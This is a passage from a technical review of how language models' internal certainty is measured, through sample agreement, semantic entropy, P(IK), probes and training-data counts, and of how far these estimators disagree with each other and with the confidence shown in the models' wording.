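Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more. In the Canberra example, agreement is 0.65 at temperature 1, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. The same wording, with a decisiveness of 0.70, therefore slightly overstates the model's certainty at temperature 1 and greatly understates it at 0.1.

Other sampling settings have similar effects. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, 0.9 in their study. In this example, the first three tokens total 0.95, so the fourth city could never appear, and agreement on Canberra would rise to 0.68.

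Most studies that compare temperatures look for the one at which the certainty measure best predicts errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues reported little sensitivity to the sampling settings, but Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues found a substantial effect in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026). For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering trivia questions from TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.755 at a temperature of 1, 0.833 at 0.5 and 0.849 at a temperature tuned on separate questions with known answers.

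This kind of tuning fits the score to an answer key, which is also the drawback of dividing an RLHF model's logits by 2.5. A temperature of 1 seems best for measuring what the model favours, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To measure how consistently a product answers its users, it is better to use the product's own temperature.

A low temperature can also make errors look more certain. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which samples from points within a model's reasoning, says that low temperatures lead to underestimates of uncertainty and high ones add unrelated noise.

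According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically return token probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user sampled at. A researcher who samples answers at 0.5 and weights them by these probabilities is therefore mixing two distributions.

### Deciding which answers match

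Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to test whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, given the question. The model's results matched the researchers' own labels on 92.7% of TriviaQA pairs and 95.5% of pairs from CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this test.

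Strict entailment can separate answers that most readers would treat as the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The judge put the year and the full date in separate groups because the year does not entail the full date, so the model appeared uncertain. The entropy of these three answers is 0.64, but it would have been 0 if the judge had grouped them together. Cao and colleagues use a looser rule that groups answers when neither contradicts the other. This rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but it could also merge a vague answer with a specific one about which the model is uncertain.

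Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out that the judge can also be inconsistent, matching answer A with B and B with C but not A with C. When this happens, the groups can depend on the order of the samples, because the usual procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each group.

Some methods measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. One option is to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's output, across four models and four dataset settings, and none was best in every case.

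Matching is easier when answers have a fixed form. Arana and colleagues extracted numbers, option letters and pass/fail results, and their count-based entropy predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. But their semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, so the two measures were almost guaranteed to perform similarly. The result does not show that free-form answers can be matched without a judge.

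The table applies these choices to the Canberra example. The last column is the decisiveness (0.70) minus the certainty score, so a negative figure means the wording understates the model's certainty.

| Procedure | Certainty score | Wording minus score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at temperature 1, correct grouping | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| The judge separates "Canberra" from "It is Canberra" | 0.40 | +0.30 |
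| Nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled and reversed | 0.28 | +0.42 |

These are the values for an unlimited number of samples. Real studies usually draw between five and twenty.

### The noise in a small sample

If the true agreement is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *M* independent samples is

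√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *M* = 10, the standard error is about 0.145, so an observed agreement of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 samples.

This noise alone can create a mismatch. Suppose the true agreement is 0.7 on every question and a model's wording is perfectly faithful, with a decisiveness of exactly 0.7 each time. With ten samples per question, the mean absolute gap between decisiveness and measured agreement would still be about 0.11. Noise also weakens correlations. If true agreement varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.20 and the wording tracked it perfectly, noise of 0.145 would reduce the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.81.

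The average signed difference between wording and agreement is more reliable, because errors in both directions cancel out over many questions. They don't cancel out if the researcher picks the majority answer from the same samples used to measure agreement. A model split evenly between two answers has a true agreement of 50%, but the more common answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average.

Small samples miss rare answers, so a count-based estimate of entropy is too low on average. In the Canberra example, 60% of ten-sample sets would miss the fourth city, and the average estimate would be 0.68, while the true entropy is 0.79. An estimate from *M* samples also cannot exceed ln *M*, which is 1.61 for five samples, however many answers the model could give. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

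Some corrections estimate the total probability of unseen answers from the answers that appear exactly once. If three of ten sampled answers appear only once, the estimate is 0.3. But if seven are Canberra and three are Sydney, no answer appears only once, so the estimate is zero. McCabe and Huang instead use a formula that takes a value for the unseen probability and returns the amount a sample of that size should miss. Their estimate is the value for which the formula returns the same number. They tested this method on ten draws from each of 72 simulated distributions with known entropy. It had the lowest average error of the methods they compared whenever there were more possible answers than draws.

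### How many samples are enough?

A few samples can be enough to rank answers by certainty, but measuring the level of certainty may take more. When Lamb and colleagues raised the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model, AUROC barely changed. Calibration improved, but the gains levelled off after about ten samples. Using five samples, Arana and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o was wide (0.51 to 0.77) because the model made so few errors.

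Cao and colleagues compared methods using 2, 4, 8 and 16 extra samples. Their own method turns the groups into a multiple-choice question, adds "None of the above" and reads the probability the model gives to each option. It was competitive using 2 extra samples, whereas some other methods needed up to 16. But it requires token probabilities, and its score partly reflects how the model judges a list of answers.

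Measuring the level of uncertainty takes more samples. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with estimates from 100, using five models of up to 12 billion parameters. With ten samples, both discrete semantic entropy and the version that uses token probabilities were too low on average. The error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, some of which have many acceptable answers. The mean squared error on this set was between 1.64 and 2.04, and a correction for unseen answers reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. Even 100 samples may miss some answers, so the true errors could be larger.

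*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the semantic entropy of GPT-4o's solutions to 175 programming problems. The entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, then grew much more slowly. A study that used only five samples would have reported little more than half the entropy found with thirty.

Ten samples may therefore be enough to test whether wording becomes firmer as agreement rises, if the analysis accounts for the weakened correlation. They are often too few to measure the gap between a single answer's wording and the model's certainty, or the entropy of an open question. Grouping errors also distort entropy estimates. McCabe and colleagues note that the estimate rises when a judge fails to match equivalent answers and falls when answers are missing from the sample, so it could look accurate because the two errors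 cancel.

### Errors that repeat

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples varied. The first range is low partly because the researchers selected those errors for their agreement. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors where the samples varied, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking for agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

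Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such errors. It is meant to find confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

Repeated errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses agreement to decide whether an answer is true. They are less of a problem for measuring internal certainty, because the model does favour the false answer, as the model trained on conspiracy forums did. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a model knows the answer. Full agreement doesn't prove complete certainty either. If a model gives 5% of its probability to other answers, 15 samples will still all agree 46% of the time.

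### Questions with several right answers

Answers can also vary when the model knows the subject well. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. Both answers are right, and the samples mentioned the July handover. By contrast, on a question about the energy changes in a battery-powered torch, a model's ten samples split evenly between two options because the model sometimes treated the battery as a store of electrical rather than chemical energy. An even split gives an agreement of 0.5 whether the question is unclear or the model lacks knowledge.

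Nan and colleagues had a second model read the ten answers and identify the cause. To check its labels, they clarified the questions and sampled again. Entropy fell sharply for questions the second model had labelled ambiguous and changed little where it had identified missing knowledge as the cause. The answers therefore contain information that the entropy score leaves out.

Open-ended questions make the problem worse. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset in which a question can have up to 722 acceptable answers, and they describe their scores as indicators of diversity in meaning, not direct measures of factual error. Suppose a model is asked to name a European capital and chooses evenly among 40 of them. Its agreement on "Paris" is 0.025, and its semantic entropy is 3.69, about 1.6 times the maximum for ten samples. If it answers "Paris" without hedging, a study could report a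 gap of 0.975.

The low agreement accurately reflects that the model does not favour Paris over the other capitals. But the wording means only that Paris is a correct answer, and the model may be almost certain of that. In Matta and colleagues' terms, the credence *c* is then close to 1, while the generation probability *g* is 0.025. Sampling faithfulness, the assumption that the two are equal, fails here even if the model knows every capital in Europe.

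## How is certainty read from a trained predictor or from the training data?

A model that knows every European capital will give different answers when asked repeatedly to name one, so measuring agreement between its samples makes it look less certain than it is. A predictor trained on examples of right and wrong answers avoids this problem because it estimates whether the answer will be correct, and any European capital would be. "Training probability" can mean this predictor's output. It can also mean how often a fact appears in the model's training text, which anyone with that text can count without running the model.

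### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(True) applies to a particular answer, whereas P(IK), short for "I know", applies to a question. It is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated before it has written anything. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and marked them against the answer key. A question with 20 right answers went into the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output, called a value head, that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability *p*. They then trained the head and the model together to minimise the cross-entropy, which for this question is

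−(20 log *p* + 10 log(1 − *p*))

This is smallest at *p* = 20/30, so the training target is the share of sampled answers that are right.

In the Canberra example, 65% of the samples are correct, so the target for P(IK) is 0.65, the same as the agreement. Suppose the model instead gave 0.65 to Sydney and 0.30 to Canberra. Agreement on its main answer would still be 0.65, but the P(IK) target would fall to 0.30. If the model wrote "Sydney" with a decisiveness of 0.70, its wording would overstate its certainty by 0.05 measured against agreement and by 0.40 measured against a perfect P(IK).

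Lucky guesses can also raise the target. If a model were asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picked one of those numbers at random, it would be right about 75% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the researcher Owain Evans.

On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was well calibrated for the 52-billion-parameter model and had an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Training on those tasks as well raised the figures to 0.987, 0.881 and 0.853. The change of task hurt calibration more than AUROC. On Lambada, the predictor trained only on TriviaQA gave low scores to almost everything, so a study using it there could report that the model's text was severely overconfident when the scores were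 low because the predictor hadn't been trained on that kind of question.

### Fitting a probe

A probe leaves the model unchanged. The researcher runs the model on a set of questions, records its activations at a chosen layer and token, and marks each answer as right or wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the activations for one token at one layer are 4,096 numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

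*P*(correct | *f*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *f* + *b*)))

Here *f* is the list of activations, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation in the training examples. The probe multiplies each one by its own weight in *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*k* log *P* + (1 − *k*) log(1 − *P*)]

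over *N* answers, where the target *k* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The activations come from the model, but the weights depend on the answer key.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used the same kind of probe with a different target. For each question, they recorded the activations for the greedy answer, drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimised the squared distances from the two group means. They then trained the probe to predict each question's group, which required no answer key. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the activations at the end of the question.

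A probe trained to predict entropy comes closer to measuring internal certainty than one trained to predict correctness. For the model that learned from conspiracy forums, a good entropy probe would indicate high certainty about the false claims the model repeats, whereas a good correctness probe would give those claims a low score.

The entropy probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it was trained only on questions without passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not only to the wording of the question, though it could also have learned that longer prompts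 are easier.

Entropy probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the tasks they were trained on. On tasks left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was on average 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, and that correctness probes may learn which subjects the model is good at. Sampling ten answers and computing their entropy still detected errors better than either probe.

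An entropy probe's output is also hard to compare with decisiveness. A score of 0.9 means the entropy is probably above the threshold, not that the model is 10% certain. The threshold also depends on the other questions in the training set.

### Certainty or difficulty?

A correctness probe can predict errors without measuring how strongly the model favours its answers. Suppose a model gets half of all questions about capitals right, and a probe has learned to recognise such questions and score them 0.5. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra" in every sample, without hedging. If we treat the probe's score as the model's certainty, the text appears to overstate that certainty by 0.5, although the model strongly favours the answer. Checking the probe's calibration would not reveal the problem, because half of the answers it scores at 0.5 are wrong.

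Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone can predict errors. They used a separate language model with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier received no information from Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The question's subject was one clue, since Llama did much better in some fields than in others, and so was its form, since yes/no questions are easier to guess correctly.

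On ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts, the classifier that saw only the question had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's activations. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the figures fell to 0.58 and 0.70. Seo and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to information about the model itself, which would contribute 0.06 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two kinds of information add up. Hard questions also tend to make a model less certain, so some of what the classifier detects in the question may be a real cause of uncertainty. But the large drop on new subjects suggests that much of the probe's original success came from recognising the subject. A score based on the probabilities of the first answer token, with the model told to answer in one word,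 did not drop (0.69 before and 0.73 after).

Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same concern about P(IK). They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it got right itself. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to the model, but the effect on these questions was small.

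Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors were given only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This is weak evidence because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. When the predictors were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted whether they were correct more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A predictor can evidently improve by knowing more about the world, without access to the certainty of the model that answered.

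Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared difficulty for people with difficulty for models, using competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the models' activations predicted these human ratings with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rates came from five samples per problem, but the gap was also large for the Qwen models, which had 50.

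The same experiments suggest that probes learn more than general difficulty. For the larger Qwen model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the success rate, compared with 0.47 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. For GPT-OSS, the probes also predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did.

Activations can contain information about difficulty separate from uncertainty about the next token. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a difficulty probe remained correlated with difficulty after controlling for prompt length and topic. For two of the models, the entropy of the first token added almost no information beyond the probe's score. Training a probe to predict entropy does not separate the two properties either. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), such a probe predicted higher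 entropy for mathematics problems labelled as more difficult. The model may well have been less certain about the harder problems, but a probe that only detected difficulty would produce the same pattern.

A probe may find information that the model does not use. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained difficulty probes on four models. The probes' scores had correlations of at least 0.926 with one another, and surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the scores. The researchers then shifted a Qwen model's activations along the direction the probe had found. In this test, the shift changed the probe's readings in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning.

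### What makes a probe work?

Probe studies often differ in their inputs, labels and test data all at once, so it is hard to tell why one does better than another. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately. They compared 19 inputs on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using seven datasets of short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Most datasets had about 1,000 questions, with four fifths used for training.

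Simple inputs did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Activations averaged over all tokens and layers had a mean AUROC of 0.83. A set of measures comparing attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own earlier output reached 0.82. Using the mean probability of the top token gave an AUROC of only 0.57, but using the ten highest token probabilities together gave 0.75. More complex probes helped some weak inputs but improved strong ones little. For the strong inputs, 128 to 256 labelled answers usually gave most of the benefit.

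The probes were much less well calibrated than these rankings might suggest. The probe on average activations had the best AUROC but a mean ECE of 0.23. The best-calibrated input, Internal Variance, still had an ECE of 0.15. It combines token entropy with two measures of how much activations differ between layers. These probes could help test whether wording becomes firmer as the score rises, but errors this large could easily create or hide a gap between the certainty expressed in the wording and the certainty given by the score.

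The labels and prompts also affected how well the probes performed. On 100 SciQ answers, ROUGE-L, which marks answers by word overlap, agreed with a human on 55%, while a language model judge agreed on 94%. Probes trained on the judge's labels performed best. On two multiple-choice datasets, asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made the probes less accurate than asking for the answer alone, although the model's accuracy did not fall. Asking for longer reasoning recovered some of the probes' lost accuracy.

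The simple inputs largely lost their advantage when the question format changed. Srey and colleagues tested probes on Qwen-3-8B using datasets the probes had not been trained on, and the table gives the average AUROC.

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same question format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt and earlier output | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
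| Activations at the last token and layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal Variance held up best for this model, though the inputs ranked quite differently for Gemma-3-12B. The results suggest that a probe on raw activations partly learns what correct answers look like in one type of test. A researcher who trains it on trivia and applies it to yes/no questions may find a mismatch that reflects the new format.

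Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on all seven datasets to individual claims in longer texts about subjects such as cities, books and films. For Qwen-3-8B, the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.69 across eight subject areas, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for a score computed directly from the logits. On Gemma, the best methods that needed no training did slightly better than the best probe, but none of the methods was very accurate on either model.

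In a further test, a different model read the text that Qwen-3-8B had written, and the probe used that model's activations instead. With Internal Variance as the input, the average AUROC was 0.69 using the smaller Qwen3-4B, 0.68 using Qwen-3-8B itself, and 0.64 using Gemma. Models with similar training may be uncertain about the same facts, so this does not prove that the original probe ignored Qwen-3-8B's certainty. But since another model's activations can predict the errors equally well, success at predicting errors cannot show that a probe measures the certainty of the model that wrote the text.

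### Counting facts in the training data

A training-data estimator can count how often an entity, a pair of entities or a wording appears. It requires access to the training text, so much of the research uses OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data, including a large collection called Dolma. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) also compared Dolma counts with answers from Llama and Qwen models, but it notes that how much Dolma overlaps with those models' training data is unknown. Dolma counts may therefore not even measure those models' exposure accurately.

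There is good evidence that how often a fact appears in the training data affects how a model stores it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a simple linear function could reproduce relations inside a model, such as that between a country and its largest city. In two OLMo models, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two entities appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the frequency of each entity alone. Counting the pair therefore seems better than counting one name, although the linearity of a relation doesn't measure whether the model's answer is accurate or how certain the model is about it.

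Frequency can also influence which answer a model gives. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes an early "frequency phase", in which a model comparing two entities relies on how common they are. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from scratch and tested it every 200 steps on nine comparison tasks, such as choosing the larger of two entities. On seven of the tasks, the phase appeared within 200 steps and lasted until the end of the 1,000 steps examined. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* also attributes differences in how models handle equivalent facts to the frequency of the entities. Its main results use greedy answers, so they show which answer a model gives but not how strongly the model favours that answer.

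The evidence on confidence is more direct but concerns single tokens. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) grouped tokens by their frequency in a fine-tuning dataset and measured the confidence of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Average confidence was 0.68 for tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times and 0.88 for tokens that occurred more than 100,000 times. The most common tokens include words like "the", which grammar often makes easy to predict, so the trend does not show that a model is more certain about common facts. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training examples that influence a model's stated confidence. It searches pretraining and later training data for OLMo models, but only later training data for Llama 3.

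Even a perfect count measures exposure rather than the model's state. Two models trained on the same text have the same counts, even if they differ in size or in what they learned. Relations became almost perfectly linear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after far fewer joint appearances of the two names than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning can sharply change the probabilities a model gives to its answers without changing the pretraining counts. A count of names also includes passages that deny a claim or mention both names for another reason. "Sydney" may well appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but that would not mean a model favours Sydney as the capital.

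The prompt can change a model's certainty too. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the number of times the fact occurred in the training data had not changed.

A count also doesn't convert naturally to a certainty between 0 and 1. If a fact occurs 500 times in the training data, a researcher has to decide what certainty that implies before comparing it with the model's wording. Fitting a curve that predicts correct answers from counts would give a probability, but that probability would estimate how often models are right about facts of that frequency.

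## How far do the methods disagree on the same answers?

Most comparisons of estimators report how well each one predicts whether answers are right, which does not show how far two estimators agree. Two estimators can differ in how they rank the answers, how high their scores are, or how well they predict errors, and they can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others.

Suppose three estimators score the same six answers, three of which are right.

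| Answer | Correct | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Estimator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| D | no | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| E | no | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| F | no | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All three estimators have an AUROC of 0.89. Estimators 1 and 2 also have the same calibration error, because both assign scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 to the right answers and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 to the wrong ones. But the Spearman correlation between their scores is only 0.09. A researcher who flags every answer that scores below 0.5 would flag C, E and F using Estimator 1, but A, D and F using Estimator 2. Estimator 3 ranks the answers in the same order as Estimator 1, but its average score is 0.77 instead of 0.53. None of its scores is below 0.5, so the researcher would flag nothing.

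An estimator can have a high AUROC without using the answer at all. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They gave each question a random difficulty *d* between 0 and 1 and made each answer right with probability 1 − *d*. An estimator that returned 1 − *d* for every answer had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.01, although it could not tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

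### Which method predicts errors best?

Trained probes did best in an early systematic comparison, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. It compared probes with sequence probability, stated confidence, the probability of the token "Yes" when the model is asked about a fact, and agreement among ten samples. Each method was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the items above each threshold are correct. The chance level is the share of correct items in the test.

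One test used statements about simple facts, half of them false. The probes scored about 0.3 higher than sequence probability on average, and only stated confidence in one Mistral model came close. Another test used PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. The models answered only 11% to 27% of these questions correctly. The probes again did best, but their scores were lower, and nearly all the other results were close to chance.

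The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers trained the probes for statements on about 54,000 labelled examples of the same kind, while the other methods had no training. The probes' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31 on statements made from PopQA. For the PopQA questions, the researchers computed sequence probability from the question's tokens, not the answer's. This method's poor result shows that a predictable question is a weak sign that the model knows the answer, but it is not evidence against estimators that score the answer itself.

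Later comparisons found that no method was consistently best. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared stated confidence, sequence probability, similarity among samples, and CoCoA, which multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, sequence probability had the best AUROC (0.84, against 0.79 for CoCoA), but CoCoA was better calibrated. On TriviaQA, sequence probability and CoCoA tied with an AUROC of 0.84, while similarity among samples had a lower AUROC (0.79) but the lowest calibration error. The best method depended on the dataset and the measure of success, even though every result came from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

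Changing the model can also reverse the ranking. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 16 methods on five models that answered without writing out any reasoning. One method, EigV, estimates how many distinct meanings a set of samples contains from the similarities among them. On TriviaQA, sequence probability had a higher AUROC than EigV for Qwen3-4B (0.85 against 0.76) but a lower one for Llama-3.2-1B (0.62 against 0.81). On programming problems, both methods were near chance for the Qwen model (0.48), while P(True) reached 0.64. The programming figures have margins of error of about 0.04 to 0.05, so they support a difference between the methods but not its exact size.

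*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of instruction tuning. It tested on 2,000 TriviaQA questions whether uncertainty estimates were higher when the model assigned less probability to the right answer, using a score that can be read like an AUROC. For Qwen2.5-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.87 on the base version and 0.73 on the tuned version, while a small neural network trained on the model's activations scored 0.69 and 0.80 respectively. The ranking also reversed for Gemma 3, but semantic entropy stayed ahead in both versions of Llama 3.1.

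Wang and Zhang compared methods that use only a model's output and found that different methods did well on open questions than on questions with listed options. When the options were known, methods that used the list had an advantage. On open questions, good approaches included asking the model to compare several candidate answers and combining its stated confidence with repeated sampling. Methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions. This suggests that the signals contain partly different information, although averaging noisy measures of the same thing can also improve a score.

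### A reversal between multiple choice and free text

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probability of the chosen option letter was the best calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.11. Agreement among ten samples came next, followed by the certainty that readers would infer from the model's hedges. The percentages the model stated were the worst calibrated.

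The researchers then removed the answer options and had five instruction-tuned models answer 500 questions per language in free text. The logit-based score had an ECE of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for hedged wording, even though token probabilities had appeared to be the best-calibrated measure in the multiple-choice results.

The reversal is less clear than it looks, because the formula for the logit-based score changed along with the format. For multiple choice, the score was the share of probability on one option. For free text, it was the mean probability of the answer's tokens, including easily predicted filler words. The researchers did not test agreement among samples in free text, or the total probability of all wordings of an answer. The two methods they tested had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56, so neither was much use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is good evidence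 against assuming that a calibration finding for multiple choice also holds for written answers, but weak evidence that hedges are a better measure of certainty in general.

### How much do the levels differ?

Estimators with similar AUROCs can give scores at very different levels. Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models with at least 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for PopQA, averaged over the models. The last column, sensitivity, measures how much more the score varies between answers to the same question that differ in meaning than between answers that mean the same.

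| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Sequence probability after Platt scaling | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA, a probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Sequence probability and P(IK) are almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration errors are 0.39 and 0.08 respectively. Calibration can improve without any change in this separation. Platt scaling lowers the calibration error by 0.11 but leaves the AUROC at 0.84, because it preserves the order of the answers.

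The calibration gap between sequence probability and P(IK) nearly disappears on SciQ, a set of science questions. Both have an AUROC of 0.68, and their calibration errors are 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. P(IK)'s training on labelled answers helps keep its scores near the accuracy rate. Nothing forces sequence probability to match that rate, so it may be close on one dataset and far off on another.

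Averages over models could hide some of the detail, but the same pattern occurs within a single model. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues reported these results:

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities and differ only in that perplexity corrects for length. That correction barely changed the AUROC but nearly tripled the calibration error. A researcher comparing the two scores by AUROC would see little difference, but the choice between them could change whether the model's text appears to overstate its certainty.

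Average scores are easier to interpret than calibration errors, but they are comparable only if the methods score the same answers. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, the model's average certainty was 38% when measured by similarity among samples and 65% when measured by sequence probability. The two sets of answers were not identical, since accuracy was 51% for the sampling method and 61% for sequence probability. The 65% also depends on how the researchers rescaled the sequence probabilities.

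The sampling score has a peculiarity of its own. It averages the similarity between every pair of samples, not only those that include the main answer. In the Canberra example, with shares of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 for the three cities, agreement is 0.65, but the chance that two random samples name the same city is

0.65² + 0.30² + 0.05² = 0.515

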